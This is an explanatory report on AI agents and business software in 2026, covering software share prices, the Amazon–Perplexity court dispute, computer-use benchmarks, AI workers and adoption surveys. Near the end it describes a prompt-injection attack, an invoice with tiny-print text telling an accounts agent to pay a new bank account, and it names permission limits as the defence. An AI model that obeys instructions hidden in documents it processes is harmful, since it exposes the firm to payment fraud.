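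Altman's distinction would not have predicted this gain. Customers buy CrowdStrike's software because it stops attacks, and it would be just as useful if another company held their authoritative records. AI has worsened the problem that the software solves. Cheaper code may also help competitors build security products, but so far the extra demand seems to have mattered more.

### Good results and falling shares

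Besides Thomson Reuters, investors sold shares in other companies that had seemed well protected. Intuit's accounting and tax software depends on constantly changing rules, but its shares opened about 19 per cent lower one day in May even though its quarterly results had beaten forecasts, according to Barchart. SAP's shares fell 15 per cent in January after it forecast a "slight deceleration" in its cloud business, as The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* reports.

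None of these falls shows that customers were leaving. Share prices also depend on interest rates. In the earlier example, a company was worth 2,000 when investors expected growth of 5 per cent and wanted a return of 10 per cent. If higher interest rates led them to want 11 per cent, the company would be worth 100/0.06, or about 1,670, a fall of 17 per cent with no change in sales. Rates can't easily explain a 19 per cent fall in one company's shares in one morning, but they can affect the whole industry over a year.

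Investors may also be right to worry about these companies. An agent that prepares a small business's accounts could reduce what the business owner is willing to pay Intuit, even if Intuit keeps the records and follows every tax rule.

### Takeovers and a bankruptcy

Besides buying Fin, Salesforce has agreed to buy the marketing company Braze for about $5.6 billion and Cresta, which also automates customer service, for $2.7 billion. The combined $6.3 billion for Fin and Cresta fits Activant's warning quite well, because Salesforce already had the customers' records and its own agents but still wanted what newer companies had built. The owners of those companies did well out of the deals, so a takeover doesn't necessarily mean that AI has hurt the company being bought.

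CrowdStrike was also in a strong position when it planned its takeover of Zscaler, another security company. It is paying the $43.9 billion entirely in its own shares. Their price had roughly doubled since January, so it needed only about half as many as it would have then.

The best-known failure of the autumn was Character.AI, which sold AI chatbots that play characters for entertainment. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In its filing, the company said that AI entertainment had "proven to be costly to develop and grow", and also mentioned lawsuits and regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the company had a large audience but was still spending much more than it earned.

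Character.AI sold to consumers and was never a typical SaaS company. It blamed high costs in its bankruptcy filing, so its failure is not evidence that cheap code destroys software businesses. Character.AI and C3.ai do both show that selling AI does not in itself protect a company.

### Does AI increase demand for established software?

On the most hopeful reading of the year's results, agents make existing software more valuable. Adam Turnquist of the investment firm LPL Financial told Jose in October that AI had been "more of an enabler" than a disruptor for many software companies.

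Snowflake provides the best evidence for this. Its AI assistant, CoWork (unrelated to Anthropic's Claude Cowork), lets employees ask questions about company data in ordinary language. In the October quarter, people who used Snowflake only through CoWork accounted for 21 per cent of its user growth, up from 5 per cent in the previous quarter. Many of them had probably never analysed data themselves. If an assistant lets people use a product they couldn't use before, AI has created demand and not just taken over existing work.

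But the software company doesn't keep all the money. Snowflake has promised to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud service over about five years, partly to support its AI products. The Boston Consulting Group, quoted by 刘, says that software companies can accept gross margins of 50 to 60 per cent when they first launch AI products. It warns that some products relying on the most advanced models may never reach the 80 to 90 per cent possible with traditional software.

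The extra demand could also disappear quickly. A customer that decides its agents are running too many expensive queries can cut its use of Snowflake within days, while a customer with unwanted Salesforce seats usually has to wait until the contract ends. *Snowflake 2027财年Q3营收增长43%至17.4亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that revenue customers had contracted for but Snowflake had not yet earned grew by 21 per cent in the October quarter, down from about 30 per cent in the quarter before. That is much slower than the growth in sales and a faint sign of caution, though it may only reflect when large customers signed their contracts.

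### Are long contracts hiding the losses?

Pessimists have a good reason to distrust Salesforce's steady growth. At the end of October, the company had $65.3 billion of future revenue under contract, including $33.6 billion due within a year, according to 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026). That $33.6 billion equals nearly three quarters of Salesforce's forecast revenue for the financial year. Most of it would still arrive even if many customers had already decided to leave.

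Suppose a vendor's customers all have three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, and 12 per cent of them decide today not to renew. Only a third of those can leave in the first year, which cuts the vendor's annual sales rate by 4 per cent by the end of it. Because they leave gradually, revenue for that year is only 2 per cent lower than it would have been. A vendor that would otherwise have grown by 11 per cent would report growth of about 9 per cent, and few outsiders would notice anything wrong.

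Benioff's statement that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts makes this more plausible, but the accounts don't clearly show longer commitments. Contracted revenue due within a year grew by 14 per cent and the total by 10 per cent, so the part due later grew by only about 6 per cent. If customers were signing longer contracts, that part should have grown faster than the rest. Informatica's contracts or the timing of large renewals may explain the difference.

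Old contracts can't explain the gains, though. Snowflake's customers increased their spending by 29 per cent, and CrowdStrike's added $419 million of annual subscriptions in three months, which no old contract required them to do. Contracts also did little to protect C3.ai, which lost more than a third of its revenue in one quarter.

It is still early to judge companies like Salesforce. If a vendor's three-year contracts end at evenly spaced times, only about 28 per cent of those in force when Altman spoke in February would have come up for renewal by early December, and the last would run until early 2029.

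## Can agents use a service without its owner's consent?

An agent can often use a service without the service owner's consent if a customer gives it access to their account, but the owner can make this difficult. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon has since turned to contract law, and in September it blocked a similar agent made by Meta. Salesforce and several other business software companies have let agents in on terms the companies help set.

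Altman repeated on TBPN that every company was an API company "whether they want to be or not". The bold part of this claim was that companies have no choice. If an agent can do through a customer's account what it would otherwise do through an official API, the company in effect has an API that it didn't design and may not be able to charge for.

### Three ways to order a taxi

One of Altman's examples was ordering an Uber through ChatGPT, according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman on Codex 5.3, the Frontier platform* (2026). Suppose someone with an account at a taxi company asks an agent for a car to the airport at 6 a.m.

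If the company offers an API, the agent sends the pickup address, destination and time, gets back a price, and sends a second request to confirm. With MCP, the company publishes a list of what an agent can ask for, such as a price or a booking, in a form that any compatible agent can read. The agent's maker then doesn't have to write a separate connection for every taxi company.

If there is no API, the agent can use the company's website. It takes a screenshot, works out where to click, clicks, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. A simple order might take ten of these steps.

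The agent could also write a small program that sends the company's servers the same requests the website does. Writing it takes some effort, but the agent can reuse it for the next order. The company never promised to keep those requests the same, so any update may break the program.

| Route | Who grants access | What it costs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or MCP | The owner and the customer | Any fee the owner sets, and a little computing | The owner withdraws access or changes its terms |
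| Computer use | The customer | Computing for every screen, and time | A redesigned page, an identity check or a wrong click |
| Code the agent writes | The customer | Computing to write and repair the program | Any unannounced change to the service, or a block |

Computer use is usually the most expensive of these for a repeated task. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* reports that running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on 108 long office tasks cost about $3,870, or $36 per task. The model took an average of 318 actions per task, so each action cost about 11 cents. At that rate, a ten-step taxi order would cost about $1.10. The real cost is probably lower, because a model has less to reread in a short task and prices are falling. An agent from the company Simular did the long tasks for $15.70 each, less than half as much as Opus 4.7.

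### How well agents work a screen

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) is the newest broad test of computer use. It tested nine models on 300 tasks across computers, phones and websites, and scored only the final result, such as whether the right booking existed. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 68.5 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 66.1 per cent. People who knew how to use such software but hadn't seen the tasks averaged 77.3 per cent.

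| Where the task took place | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Linux computer | 74.6% | 95.8% |
| Website | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Android phone | 72.6% | 81.3% |
| Computer and Android phone together | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Windows computer | 78.4% | 66.7% |
| Mac | 79.8% | 54.2% |
| iPhone | 75.2% | 41.7% |

The average understates how well agents can do what Altman describes. The best agents beat people at using websites and Android phones, where customers do much of their ordering. They were poor at using iPhones, but an agent acting for an iPhone owner could order the taxi through the company's website instead.

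The mistakes can be costly. In a copy of a banking app, one agent made the same transfer twice. In a travel app, another agent made five bookings but duplicated one and missed one. A customer whose agent orders two taxis by mistake will probably complain to the taxi company, even if the company never agreed to deal with agents.

These scores also come from services that don't try to keep agents out. Shen and colleagues built many of the test apps themselves, including one for ordering taxis. XLANG Lab made its own copies of websites for another test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), partly to avoid the blocks that real sites use against bots. The results therefore show whether an agent can operate a service, but provide little evidence about whether it could do so against the owner's wishes.

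### Why long tasks are hard

Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable per step finishes a 50-step task about 61 per cent of the time, while one that is 95 per cent reliable finishes only about 8 per cent of the time.

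| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 73% |

Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. If an agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right corrects half of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99.5 per cent per step, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61 to 78 per cent. Checking is therefore as useful as clicking accurately, but the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors.

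The median task in that test takes a person 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts from several places, and a new email changes the requirements while it works. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8 per cent of the available marks but fully completed only 20.6 per cent of the tasks. The agents could usually operate the programs, but they failed because they forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check the result.

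Later models have done much better. Steel.dev lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as fully completing 41.7 per cent of tasks, though part of the gain may come from Anthropic's changes to some of the tasks and the marking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model earned 72.6 per cent of the marks at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents have already made this kind of progress on short tasks. The first version of OSWorld used tasks that take a person about two minutes. People completed 72.36 per cent of them, and the best model at launch completed 12.24 per cent. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the leading agents were above 85 per cent by July 2026. Ordering a taxi is much more like these short tasks than like filing an expenses claim.

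### How an owner can refuse

An owner can ban agents in its terms of use or require them to identify themselves. It can ask for proof that the customer is present before taking a payment, limit how many requests an account makes in an hour, charge for heavy use, block agents it recognises, or sue. Most of these measures also have drawbacks for the owner. A taxi company that sends a code to the passenger's phone before every booking will stop some agents but also annoy people who book for themselves.

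Some owners refuse access only by asking bots to stay away. In November 2025 Amazon added more of OpenAI's crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, to those banned in its robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors are asked to avoid. Modern Retail (2025) reported that one of these crawlers gets live information for people using ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file isn't legally binding and that a bot can ignore it.

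Business software vendors have more control when agents depend on their official APIs. In May 2025 Slack, which Salesforce owns, changed its API terms to stop outside companies from copying customers' messages in bulk. It also limited new commercial apps sold outside its marketplace to one request per minute for a conversation's history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, reading a channel with 9,000 messages takes ten hours. Slack exempted apps that customers build for their own use, so a firm could avoid the limit by using a coding agent to build its own connection to Slack.

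### Amazon and Perplexity

The most important legal dispute about this is between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity had agreed around late 2024 to keep its agents off Amazon, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company began using them there again when it released Comet, a web browser with an optional built-in agent. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, accused Perplexity of refusing to be open about what its agent was doing and told it to stop using Comet to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites.

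Perplexity said an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. On this view, if a customer may log in and buy a kettle, the customer's agent may do it too. Amazon thought the agent's maker also needed Amazon's permission.

A federal judge in California agreed with Amazon on 9 March 2026, finding that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation even when customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

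On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, cancelled the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the ruling depended on the meaning of "access". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, treated the Assistant as a tool, and concluded that the customer using it, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

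The way Comet works was crucial. The browser runs on the customer's computer and loads Amazon's page as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, such as where to click, for the browser to carry out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same court had found a company liable after its own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

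The judges didn't have to decide whether a customer's permission is enough or Amazon's is needed too, because they found that Perplexity itself hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. A court might still have to decide that question if an AI company's servers contacted Amazon's directly. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". That claim is too broad, because the ruling was preliminary and concerned one product.

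Earlier cases don't settle it either. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit had already allowed companies to collect publicly available web data without breaking the hacking law. But an Amazon account, with its addresses and saved cards, is behind a password. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the August decision as the first by a federal appeals court on how the law applies to AI agents. Courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow it.

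The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court turned down Amazon's request to reconsider. The case has gone back to the lower court.

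The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, called the decision "commonsense". The decision also benefits browser makers. If the maker of a tool were responsible for every page its users opened, it would be hard to distinguish the Assistant from software that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon lost its court order against Perplexity, but the ruling doesn't require it to serve agents, and it is still free to block Comet by technical means if it can.

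### Amazon's block on Meta's agent

In September Amazon also blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta that can make purchases. Meta had just launched Muse and had refused Amazon's request to exclude the Amazon store. From 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message stating that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity the next day, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depended on a technical description of Comet, so it would be much less useful to Perplexity if that description proved wrong.

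Amazon now relies on contract law in both disputes. The appeals court had expressly left that option open, but winning this way isn't easy. The customer agreed to Amazon's conditions, but the agent's maker may not have. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who use agents, but that would punish people for trying to buy from it. To win against an AI company, Amazon may have to show that the company was also bound by the conditions or wrongly led customers to break them.

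Amazon may also have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity. Muse runs in Meta's own cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so Meta's machines presumably contact Amazon's directly. Cooley lists direct contact among the facts that could have changed the result in August. The Decoder took Altman to be describing agents that write their own code to reach a service. Such agents could raise the same problem if their code runs on the AI company's servers.

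Amazon also complains that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse "has no visibility" into passwords and that it keeps them in secure storage. Both statements could be true, because Meta could store a password that the AI model never sees. Amazon would still have reason to worry about another company holding its customers' passwords, however carefully.

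Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a company that serves millions of customers. But an agent working for one customer is also a little like a friend who picks up the shopping, and shops don't usually ask friends to register. The August ruling avoided choosing between these comparisons, so courts may still have to.

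### Companies that let agents in

Anthropic asked service owners for permission in the same month as Altman's remark. The Claude Cowork connections it announced on 24 February also covered Gmail, Intuit and Salesforce. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that the connections linked directly to these applications instead of bypassing them, and gave the applications' owners more control over how agents used them.

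OpenAI did the same with ChatGPTforce, the Salesforce plugin released in December. The plugin also connects Salesforce to OpenAI's own agents, Dots. Wheatley notes that similar connections to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude came first. Because Salesforce's permissions carry over, a salesperson who can see only customers in Scotland, for example, shouldn't be able to look up a customer in Wales through ChatGPT. If an administrator removes the salesperson's access, the agent should lose access too.

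An agent would have the salesperson's permissions whether it used the official route or operated the screen. But the official route is faster and less likely to break, and it lets a firm keep better records of what the agent did. These advantages matter a lot to a business that would be in trouble if an agent changed the wrong customer's contract. OpenAI's leaders had good reason to show that agents could manage without Salesforce's cooperation, but they still chose to work with the company.

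The option of using a company's website can limit what the company charges agents' makers for its API, even if no agent uses the website. If ordering a taxi through computer use costs $1.10, a taxi company can charge about that much for the same order through its API before agents' makers have a reason to switch to the website. They might pay somewhat more for fewer mistakes. If the cost of computer use falls to 10 cents, the most the company can charge falls too. Owners that can reliably block agents from their websites don't face this limit, which is one reason to invest in blocking even if they plan to sell API access.

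### Who loses when nobody sees the screen

Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, around a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Sellers pay to appear near the top of search results because shoppers may notice their products there. Paid placement is irrelevant when an agent is told to find the cheapest suitable kettle. SiliconANGLE suggested that Amazon's real concern might be lost advertising revenue more than bad service.

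Perplexity made the same argument in court, saying that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026). In May, Amazon added its own alternative to outside agents, an AI assistant called Alexa for Shopping, to its search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). The assistant helps people choose while keeping them on Amazon's pages. Amazon's security worries may be genuine, but its own assistant makes it harder to believe they are its only reason.

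A taxi company has less advertising to lose, but its app can suggest a larger car, sell a monthly pass and remind passengers which company they are using. If an agent tells passengers only that a car will arrive at 6 a.m., they may stop caring which company sent it. Scot Wingo, who advises retailers on AI agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

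According to TBPN Digest, Altman offered Uber as a precedent for new ways of sharing revenue, because its business only made sense once people had iPhones. One weakness in the comparison is that Uber, although it depended on another company's phone, had its own app where it could advertise and sell upgrades. If customers book rides through an agent, Uber may lose the chance to do that.

Suppose a taxi company keeps $5 from each $20 fare and makes another 50 cents from advertisements and upgrades in its app. If the ride comes through an agent, the company loses the 50 cents and pays the agent's maker 5 per cent of the fare, or $1. It makes $4 instead of $5.50. For every 100 existing rides that move to agents, it would need about 38 extra rides through agents to make up the loss.

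The company could avoid the commission if customers paid for agents by subscription, as many already pay for ChatGPT. The agent's maker could also charge taxi companies for a more prominent place in the agent's suggestions. That would bring back the advertising, with a different company collecting the money, and give users a reason to distrust the agent. Altman told TBPN that OpenAI would not put ads in the model's answers.

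### When refusing pays

On the same figures, if the taxi company accepts agents, it makes $1.50 less on each ride that moves to them. If it refuses, it loses the full $5.50 each time a customer switches to a competitor, and nothing when the customer opens the app as before. Refusing is therefore better if fewer than about 27 per cent (1.50/5.50) of the customers who want to use agents would switch.

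Passengers can switch taxi companies in seconds, so many would probably leave. Khosrowshahi's willingness to let other companies' agents order Ubers makes sense given these numbers. Amazon's refusal is also reasonable, at least for now, because its customers have more reason to stay, such as its wide range of products and fast delivery, and it has more advertising to protect. Business software customers have more leverage than shoppers, because a firm that spends millions of dollars with a vendor can demand access for its agents before it renews the contract.

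"Whether they want to be or not" is therefore closest to the truth for companies with close competitors and short, simple orders. Agents can already place those orders on websites that don't resist, and the companies can't risk losing the customers. The claim is least true of Amazon, which has enough customers to refuse agents and enough money to keep going to court. The August ruling makes it harder to use hacking law against an agent that runs on the customer's computer, but it leaves most other cases undecided.

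Amazon's block on Muse doesn't yet show whether customers will tolerate a store that refuses agents for years. Muse had been available for only a few days, so hardly anyone had got used to shopping with it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks whether shoppers want agents at all. If most don't, Amazon would lose little by keeping agents out.

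## What is an AI worker, and how widely do firms use them?

An AI worker, unlike a chatbot, can start work without being asked, so a firm has to give it an account, limits and a supervisor. A quarter of US businesses now use some kind of AI. Official surveys don't count AI workers separately, but probably only a small minority of firms have one doing regular work. In August Altman kept his predictions but revised their timing. He admitted that he had expected AI to disrupt software businesses much sooner, and blamed the delay on the economy's "inertia".

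### Chatbots, assistants and workers

A chatbot, an assistant inside a program and an AI worker can all run on the same model. They differ in who starts the work and how much gets done before a person steps in. Suppose a wholesaler's customer hasn't paid a bill. An employee can ask a chatbot for a polite reminder and paste it into an email. An assistant inside the accounting program has access to the bill, so it drafts a reminder with the right amount and waits for the employee to press "send". An AI worker looks for unpaid bills every morning, sends the reminders itself and passes any dispute to a person. It keeps a note of the dispute, so it doesn't send that customer another reminder a week later.

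Altman described a similar progression in July, in an interview with the YouTube host Ti Morse. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that he divided AI products into chatbots, coding agents and a coming third wave of agents that work on their own for long periods, such as AI employees. He was still describing AI co-workers as the next stage nearly six months after warning companies to be ready for them.

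Vendors use these names loosely, and some would call the assistant in the accounting program a co-worker. As a simple check, an AI worker should get some work done even on a day when nobody opens the program.

### What a firm has to arrange

Suppose the wholesaler also wants an agent to compare suppliers' invoices with its orders and deliveries, then make the payments. Before the agent starts, the firm has to settle at least seven things.

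| Arrangement | For the invoice agent | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own account, not a clerk's login | The firm can tell the agent's actions from the clerk's, and can switch it off without locking her out |
| Access to data | Orders, deliveries and invoices, but not payroll | The agent can't leak what it can't read |
| Instructions | Accept differences under 1 per cent and query the rest | The clerks may know this rule without anyone having written it down |
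| Limits | No payment over $5,000 and no changes to bank details | One mistake or fraud can cost only so much |
| Review | A clerk checks every payment at first, and perhaps a sample later | Somebody catches mistakes before the money leaves |
| Records | A log that the agent can't edit | Staff can work out what went wrong |
| A responsible person | The head of accounts | Somebody has the authority to stop the agent and has to answer for it |

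The firm's savings depend largely on how much of the agent's work people check. Suppose the wholesaler gets 1,000 invoices a month, and a clerk needs ten minutes to process one but only four to check the agent's work. Checking every invoice takes 67 hours a month, compared with 167 to process them all by hand. Checking one in ten takes under seven hours, which saves another 60 hours, or $2,400 at $40 an hour.

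But if the agent gets 2 per cent of invoices wrong, the sample misses about 18 of the 20 errors. At $200 each, the missed errors cost $3,600, so the clerk should keep checking every invoice. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the missed errors cost $1,800, and sampling becomes cheaper than checking everything. A modest improvement in the model can therefore turn an assistant that needs approval for every step into something more like a worker.

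### OpenAI's Frontier

Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing agents, supplies the technical part of these arrangements. OpenAI based its design on how firms bring on new employees, who get an introduction to the business, access to its systems, feedback and rules.

The platform connects a firm's databases, customer records and internal programs, so agents in different departments work from the same information. Agents can use it to handle files, run code, use tools and keep memories of earlier jobs. Managers can measure the quality of the results. Each agent has its own identity and explicit permissions. The agents can come from OpenAI, another vendor or the firm itself.

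Fidji Simo told Fortune (2026) that she wanted a single platform because, with the separate agents she had known before joining OpenAI, "we were just reinforcing silos upon silos". At the wholesaler, for example, a sales agent might promise a customer more credit on the same day that the accounts agent sends a final demand for payment.

A platform can enforce a $5,000 limit, but someone at the wholesaler, such as the head of accounts, has to choose it. Using a single platform also makes the firm more dependent on one vendor. OpenAI says that Frontier uses open standards and doesn't require customers to replace their existing systems, which should make it easier to leave, but the agents' memories and the firm's measures of good work may be harder to move. The vendor can also change its plans. At Frontier's launch, OpenAI named its Atlas browser as one of the places where employees could work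 with the agents. By August it had shut Atlas down because it needed the staff elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

### Forward-deployed engineers

OpenAI also sends some customers its own staff, called forward-deployed engineers. OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer* describes the work as finding a suitable problem, designing and building the system, and working with the customer's engineers to get it into regular use. OpenAI judges the forward-deployed engineers partly by whether the customer uses the result. These engineers also tell OpenAI's researchers where the models fall short.

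Such an engineer might spend the first week at the wholesaler watching clerks handle invoices. One clerk may know that a certain supplier always bills for pallets separately. If nobody tells the agent this, it will query every invoice from that supplier.

OpenAI's main customer example is an agent that investigates failed hardware tests. It gathers test logs, documents and code, then suggests the most likely cause. The agent cut the time per failure from about four hours to a few minutes. The job suits an agent because failures happen constantly and an engineer can check the suggested cause. OpenAI doesn't name the customer, and launch announcements usually leave out failed projects.

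AI workers still seem closer to a consulting project than to a product a firm can switch on, because customers need these engineers. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 engineers who worked in teams of four and spent three months with each customer. They would finish 1,000 projects a year, enough for about 0.1% of the more than one million businesses that OpenAI says it has worked with. OpenAI has set up a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to take on more of this work, while keeping its internal team fairly small, according to the newsletter Engineering Leadership. Most firms will have to wait for simpler tools, hire a consultant or do the work themselves.

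### How many firms use AI

The best figures on AI use come from the US Census Bureau, which sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In the table, the newest US figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the figure for large firms comes from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The figure weighted by employment comes from a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The EU figure comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and the figures on agents come from *The state of AI in 2025* by the consultancy McKinsey.

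| Measure | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI in any function | 25.0% | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 |
| The same, with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 |
| Share of US employment at businesses using AI | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| EU businesses with ten or more employees using AI | 20% | 2025 |
| Businesses in four countries using AI, according to executives | 69% | Published February 2026 |
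| Organisations experimenting with agents | 39% | Summer 2025 |
| Organisations expanding their use of agents | 23% | Summer 2025 |

US use has grown steadily, from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, a rise of about two fifths.

Comparisons over a longer period are misleading, because the Census Bureau has changed its question twice. It used to ask whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent without a sudden increase in adoption. In October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with a presidential order.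 The new wording seems to have confused hardly anyone; the next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.

Businesses have predicted their own AI use accurately. At the beginning of 2025, around 9 per cent planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share did, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026). More than 20 per cent then expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7 per cent did by late June. Some businesses must have dropped their plans while others adopted AI without planning to, but the totals suggest that adoption is slow mainly because most firms planned to go slowly, not because their projects keep failing.

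Businesses slightly underestimated how widely they would use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI six months later. By November, 25 per cent were using it.

### How many have AI workers

The Census survey counts a business as an AI user whether it used ChatGPT once in two weeks to write an advertisement or has 50 agents processing orders. The share of firms with AI workers must therefore be well below 25 per cent, but the regular survey doesn't show how far below.

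McKinsey's survey is more relevant, although it predates Frontier and Claude Cowork. Of nearly 2,000 respondents, 39 per cent said their organisations had begun experimenting with agents, and another 23 per cent said theirs were expanding the use of agents somewhere in the business. No more than 10 per cent were expanding it in any single function, such as finance or customer service. Both groups have probably grown since, because agents have improved so much.

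It is even harder to find out how much work the agents do. Among US firms that used AI last winter, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. These hours don't measure how much work AI does, since an agent can work all night on a request that took a minute to write. Still, such a low average suggests that most firms had not reorganised much work around AI when surveyed.

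### Why vendors' surveys give higher numbers

Suppose a country has 100 firms, 90 with ten employees each and ten with 300 each. Fifteen of the small firms and five of the large ones use AI. A statistics office that counts firms equally will report that 20 per cent use AI. A researcher who weights firms by employment will report 42 per cent, the share of employees who work at firms that use AI. A vendor that sells only to large firms will survey the ten large ones and report 50 per cent.

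Suppose that two of the large firms use AI workers for 5 per cent of their work. Then 2 per cent of the country's firms use AI workers, which do about 0.8 per cent of the country's work. All five numbers are correct, but the vendor has an obvious reason to advertise the 50 per cent figure.

Surveys by vendors and consultants also tend to attract people who are interested in AI, since someone whose firm doesn't use it is less likely to answer a long questionnaire about it. In McKinsey's survey, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, when the Census figure was about a tenth of that. If a survey asks about "agents" without defining them, some respondents will also count ordinary chatbots.

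But commercial interest doesn't explain every high figure. Yotzov and colleagues, who work mostly at universities and central banks, got 69 per cent. Firm size probably explains part of the gap between their figure and the Census one, which rose from 18 to 32 per cent when weighted by employment.

Official figures can also be too low. Ramp, which sells payment cards and finance software to companies, argued in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the old question left out internal work such as finance and customer service, and that a software company might not know whether it produced "goods". The Census Bureau gave much the same reasons for changing the question. The new version can still miss AI use that employees don't mention to the person filling in the form.

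### What holds firms back

At Cisco's summit, Altman had no answer to how much data to give an agent. According to PYMNTS, he thought somebody would have to invent "a new kind of security or data access paradigm". Frontier's permissions help a firm enforce its decisions about access, but the firm must first know where its data is and who should see it. Many firms have never worked this out for their human staff.

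Security is harder for agents than for ordinary programs because an agent can mistake text it reads for an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, a criminal could send the wholesaler an invoice with a line in tiny print telling the agent to use a new bank account. A clerk would probably ignore the line, but an agent might follow it. The safest defence is the limit in the earlier table, because an agent without permission to change bank details can't change them, however well the criminal words the request.

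It is also unclear who pays when an agent makes a mistake. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The case suggests that a firm can't blame its software when a customer complains, but the tribunal didn't decide whether the firm can get the money back from the vendor. The August ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent doesn't settle that question either, because it was about hacking law.

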